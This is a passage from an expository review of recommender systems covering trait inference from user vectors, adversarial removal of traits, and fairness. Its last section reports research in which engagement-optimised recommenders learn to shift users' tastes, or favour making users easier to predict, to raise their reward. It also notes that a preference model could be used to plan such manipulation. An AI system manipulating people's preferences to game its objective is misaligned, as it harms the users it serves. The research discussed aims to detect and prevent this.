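*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a language model guessed people's characteristics from the ads they saw in one browsing session. The model identified gender 59% of the time, education level 43% and employment status 48%. The education and employment figures are more than double what random guessing would achieve, though always guessing the largest group would be a stricter comparison. Advertisers often choose which groups of people they want to reach, so the ads may reveal those choices rather than anything a recommender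 inferred.

### Recommenders that process a sequence of actions

Matrix factorisation ignores the order of a person's choices. Many current recommenders use transformers, which take the order into account. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) sets out how they work. The network receives a person's history as a sequence of items and gives each item a vector e. It adds another vector, p, for the item's place in the sequence, so the input at position t is

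xₜ = eₜ + pₜ.

Several layers then combine information from different positions. The network scores every available item by how likely it is to come next, and the system recommends the highest-scoring ones. Someone who watched war films last year and cartoons this week can therefore get different recommendations from someone who did the reverse. Developers call such a system a generative recommender if it generates the next action much as a language model generates the next word.

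The network calculates a user vector, a list of numbers, from the user's history on demand instead of storing a fixed one for each user. It usually does this by averaging its internal states or taking the last one. *STARS* (2025) describes a system that calculates two vectors, one for a person's general interests and one for what they are likely to want next.

Large platforms increasingly train such a network once and use its vectors for many purposes. According to *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), these user foundation models are now a standard part of industrial recommenders, including those for online shops, social feeds and advertising. Most rely on accounts with long histories, but the paper's own model, used at the advertising company Teads, has to work with the sparse histories of people browsing many different websites. It first learned to fill in hidden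 parts of browsing sequences and was then trained further to predict clicks.

*SAGA* (2026) describes a model that combines a person's actions from different parts of a service, including purchases, into one sequence. It represents each action by six attributes, such as the type of merchant and whether the person saw, clicked or completed an offer, and deliberately leaves out which item was involved. Other models then receive its last internal state, a vector, as a fixed description of the user. Every system that uses such a vector has access to any trait the vector encodes, even traits irrelevant to that system's task.

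Kozaczuk and colleagues tested what vectors of this kind contain by training two transformers on MovieLens. They looked for 14 groups defined by age, gender or occupation, using the same method as for new parents. The method ranked a group member above someone outside the group 58% of the time for one transformer and 60% for the other, where chance is 50%. The people it ranked highest were about twice as likely to belong to the group as people picked at random.

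These scores are lower than those of Resheff and colleagues, but they measure something different. A language model, rather than a classifier trained on users' ages or genders, matched tastes to groups such as retired people, so the scores depend on whether the model's associations are correct. A trained probe would probably recover more.

Other researchers have shown that transformers use what they learn about taste. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025), Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues trained a transformer only on the order in which people rated films, with no information about genre. One of its internal features had a correlation of 0.71 with a film being horror, and others tracked science fiction and animation. When the researchers changed the activation of a genre feature, the recommendations changed to match. In a different type of recommender, *From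 Knots to Knobs* (2026) found that boosting a "love story" feature moved many users' vectors towards *Titanic*.

These interventions are good evidence that recommenders use an internal model of taste, which is quite detailed for one learned only from lists of choices. But the genre features describe films at least as much as they describe people. To test for a trait such as age, researchers could compare older and younger users with similar histories, find how their activations differ, and check whether adding that difference changes the recommendations. If the histories were identical, though, the network would calculate the same vector for both groups, just as matrix factorisation gave Ana and Eli the same vector.

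### A trait or a taste?

In the example with four users, a probe can estimate age from the number that measures a taste for old films. The recommender also uses that number, since changing it would change the predictions, but only as a measure of taste. Eli's recommendations would therefore suit him even though the probe gets his age wrong.

Gender in real data seems to work in a similar way. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, surveyed 630 people about which film genres they associated with men and women. The researchers then counted how many films of each kind a user had rated and gave four classifiers these counts along with the ratings. The classifiers identified gender better than they did from ratings alone. The counts add only the films' genres and the gender people associate with them, not new facts about the user.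 The classifiers therefore identify gender at least partly from a preference for certain genres.

Researchers could use such counts as a baseline and consider only what a user vector adds to them. The extra information might still be only a finer measure of taste, such as a liking for one kind of romance. The evidence would be more convincing if a vector based on films helped predict something with no obvious link to films, such as what the person buys for their home, and if it no longer helped once researchers accounted for the person's actual age and gender.

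The distinction matters less when one trait causes many tastes. A recommender that has seen five of a new parent's purchases and correctly predicts the next twenty has learned which purchases go together, and they go together because of the baby. It can do this without a separate concept of parenthood, because the purchase patterns provide much the same information for prediction.

### Removing the trait

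If a recommender works just as well without a readable trait, perhaps it never needed the trait. Resheff and colleagues tried this with adversarial training, in which a recommender and a classifier learn at the same time. The classifier tries to read age and gender from the user vectors, while the vectors change to make recommendations better and the classifier's job harder. Each step changes a user vector u by

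u ← u − α[∂L/∂u − κ Σ ∂C/∂u],

where L is the recommender's error, C is the classifier's error on each trait, α is the step size and κ sets the strength of the removal. The minus sign before κ means that the vector moves in the direction that makes the classifier worse.

The table shows the results with κ at 0.1. Each cell gives the ordinary recommender's figure, then the figure after removal. The last column is the share of users whose latest film, which the researchers kept out of the training data, appeared in the top ten recommendations.

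| Numbers in each vector | Gender read correctly | Age bracket read correctly | Latest film in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0% → 71.3% | 41.3% → 34.3% | 3.05% → 2.88% |
| 20 | 77.6% → 71.5% | 44.2% → 34.0% | 3.00% → 2.04% |
| 50 | 77.8% → 72.2% | 44.9% → 34.6% | 2.65% → 2.22% |

After the removal, both traits could be predicted only about as well as by guessing. Resheff and colleagues emphasise the result for vectors with ten numbers, where recommendation accuracy fell only from 3.05% to 2.88%. That drop amounts to about ten users out of 6,040 and could easily be chance. With 20 numbers, the recommender lost almost a third of its accuracy, equivalent to about 58 users. The loss of accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the set-up, and the smallest loss isn't representative.

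The researchers checked whether other kinds of classifier could recover the traits. None did meaningfully better than guessing, but this check used a stronger removal, with κ at 1, which had cut the recommender's accuracy by a fifth, to 2.43%. When the same strength was used with vectors of 50 numbers, the classifier predicted gender correctly for 86.0% of users and age for 70.3%, far more than from the ordinary recommender. Resheff and colleagues suspect that training had become unstable. The method needs each person's true age and gender to remove those traits, so it can also end up adding them to the vectors.

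Small losses are hard to interpret too. In the earlier example of a film that 60% of men and 40% of women like, gender accounts for only 3% of the uncertainty about who will like it. A recommender that made full use of gender would therefore lose little accuracy without it, and a test of overall accuracy could barely distinguish it from one that ignored gender. The average can also hide larger losses for a smaller group, such as the 28% of MovieLens users who were women.

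Adversarial training also changes the film vectors along with the user vectors, so the recommender can find other ways to make the same predictions. If its predictions stayed accurate, that would show that a recommender can work without a readable trait, but the ordinary recommender may still have been using it.

The reverse experiment is to give the recommender the trait and see whether its recommendations improve. When Slokom and colleagues added gender to a small MovieLens dataset of 845 people, a standard measure of recommendation quality rose from 0.089 to 0.104. In a larger dataset of 5,755 people, adding gender lowered it slightly, from 0.074 to 0.073. Gender may help when a system has little data, whereas with more data, people's choices already provide the same useful information. This explanation is tentative because the researchers tried only two sizes of film dataset.

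More recent work removes traits from user vectors after training. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, point out that deleting records and retraining from scratch can't remove a trait that was never in the records. Removing traits one at a time can bring back those removed earlier. Their method makes a separate version of the user vectors for each trait. Each version reduces the vectors' mutual information with that trait while changing them as little as possible. The method then combines the versions in a weighted sum. They report that this hides several traits at once more effectively than earlier methods.

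Hiding a trait in a recommender's internal vectors does not guarantee that its recommendations will treat people alike. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) used MovieLens and many artificial datasets to compare how well classifiers could identify users' demographic groups from the vectors and from the recommendations. Training a recommender to hide the groups made its recommendations more similar across them, but the amount of group information left in the vectors was a poor guide to which recommender treated the groups most alike. Recommendations may therefore hardly depend on a trait that classifiers identify easily from the vectors, or still depend on one that they identify poorly.

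A recommender needs some model of a person's tastes, because without that information it could only show everyone the same list. It is less clear whether it also needs anything that would count as a specific trait, such as age or gender. That question may have no definite answer as long as the system's only evidence of either trait is what people choose.

### Training for long-term engagement

A recommender that predicts a person's next choice takes their tastes as given. One optimized to keep them engaged for months can also gain by changing their tastes. In a made-up example, someone clicks on 60% of the cooking videos a site shows them and 50% of the celebrity gossip, but after ten days of gossip they acquire a taste for it and click on 90%. The site shows them one video a day. A system that maximizes each day's clicks always shows cooking and gets about 60 clicks in 100 days. A system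 that maximizes clicks over the whole period shows gossip and gets about 86, with 5 in the first ten days and 81 in the remaining 90.

The second system needs some way to tell that showing gossip now will help later. It could have an explicit model of how people's tastes change, or it could learn from experience that showing gossip to this kind of user leads to a high total. Learning this would give it an implicit model of the change, without it having to represent the user's tastes as something it was altering.

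In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike simulated a site where showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and where accurate predictions for one kind of user attracted more users of that kind. The recommenders were trained only to predict clicks, so training did not directly reward them for influencing users. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran several recommenders side by side, copied the most successful ones and varied their settings. With this layer, predictions improved faster, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed more.

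The outer layer favoured versions whose users had become easier to predict, whatever the reason, so the individual recommenders did not have to plan to change their users. Kumar and Garrabrant had described selection between versions of a system as a weaker pressure than optimisation inside it, but here it was strong enough to reward influence over people. Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by regularly moving recommenders between groups of users, so that a recommender no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

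Micah Carroll, who also led the Overcooked experiments, worked with Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on recommenders that plan ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they trained a network on records of simulated users to predict how a recommender would change people's preferences before it was deployed. They argue that training for long-term engagement gives a system a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. In their simulations, they penalised changes that went well beyond how preferences would have developed without the recommender's interference. This could prevent manipulative behaviour while still keeping users engaged.

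People's tastes also change for good reasons, as when someone discovers jazz, so using natural development as the comparison is a judgement about which changes are acceptable. This work uses the human model as a safeguard, but a recommender could use the same predictions to plan the changes that the designers want to prevent, which is the risk of manipulation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

Both studies used simulated users whose preferences changed according to rules the researchers wrote. The results show that a learning system can exploit such changes where they exist, but they can't show how easily real people's tastes change or whether any commercial recommender has learned to change them.

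In a field experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for a sample of consenting users. During the three months around the 2020 US election, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not change significantly compared with those of users who kept the usual feed.

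This is evidence that ranking strongly affects what people do on a platform, and against a large effect on political attitudes within three months. It does not cover changes over several years, or changes in what people enjoy watching or buying, which are the subject of the simulations. Even a clear effect would not show that the recommender had learned to produce it, since tastes can also change as a side effect of showing people what they already like. To test for learned influence, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on immediate clicks or one trained on long-term engagement, then measure both groups' preferences using the same neutral selection of items.
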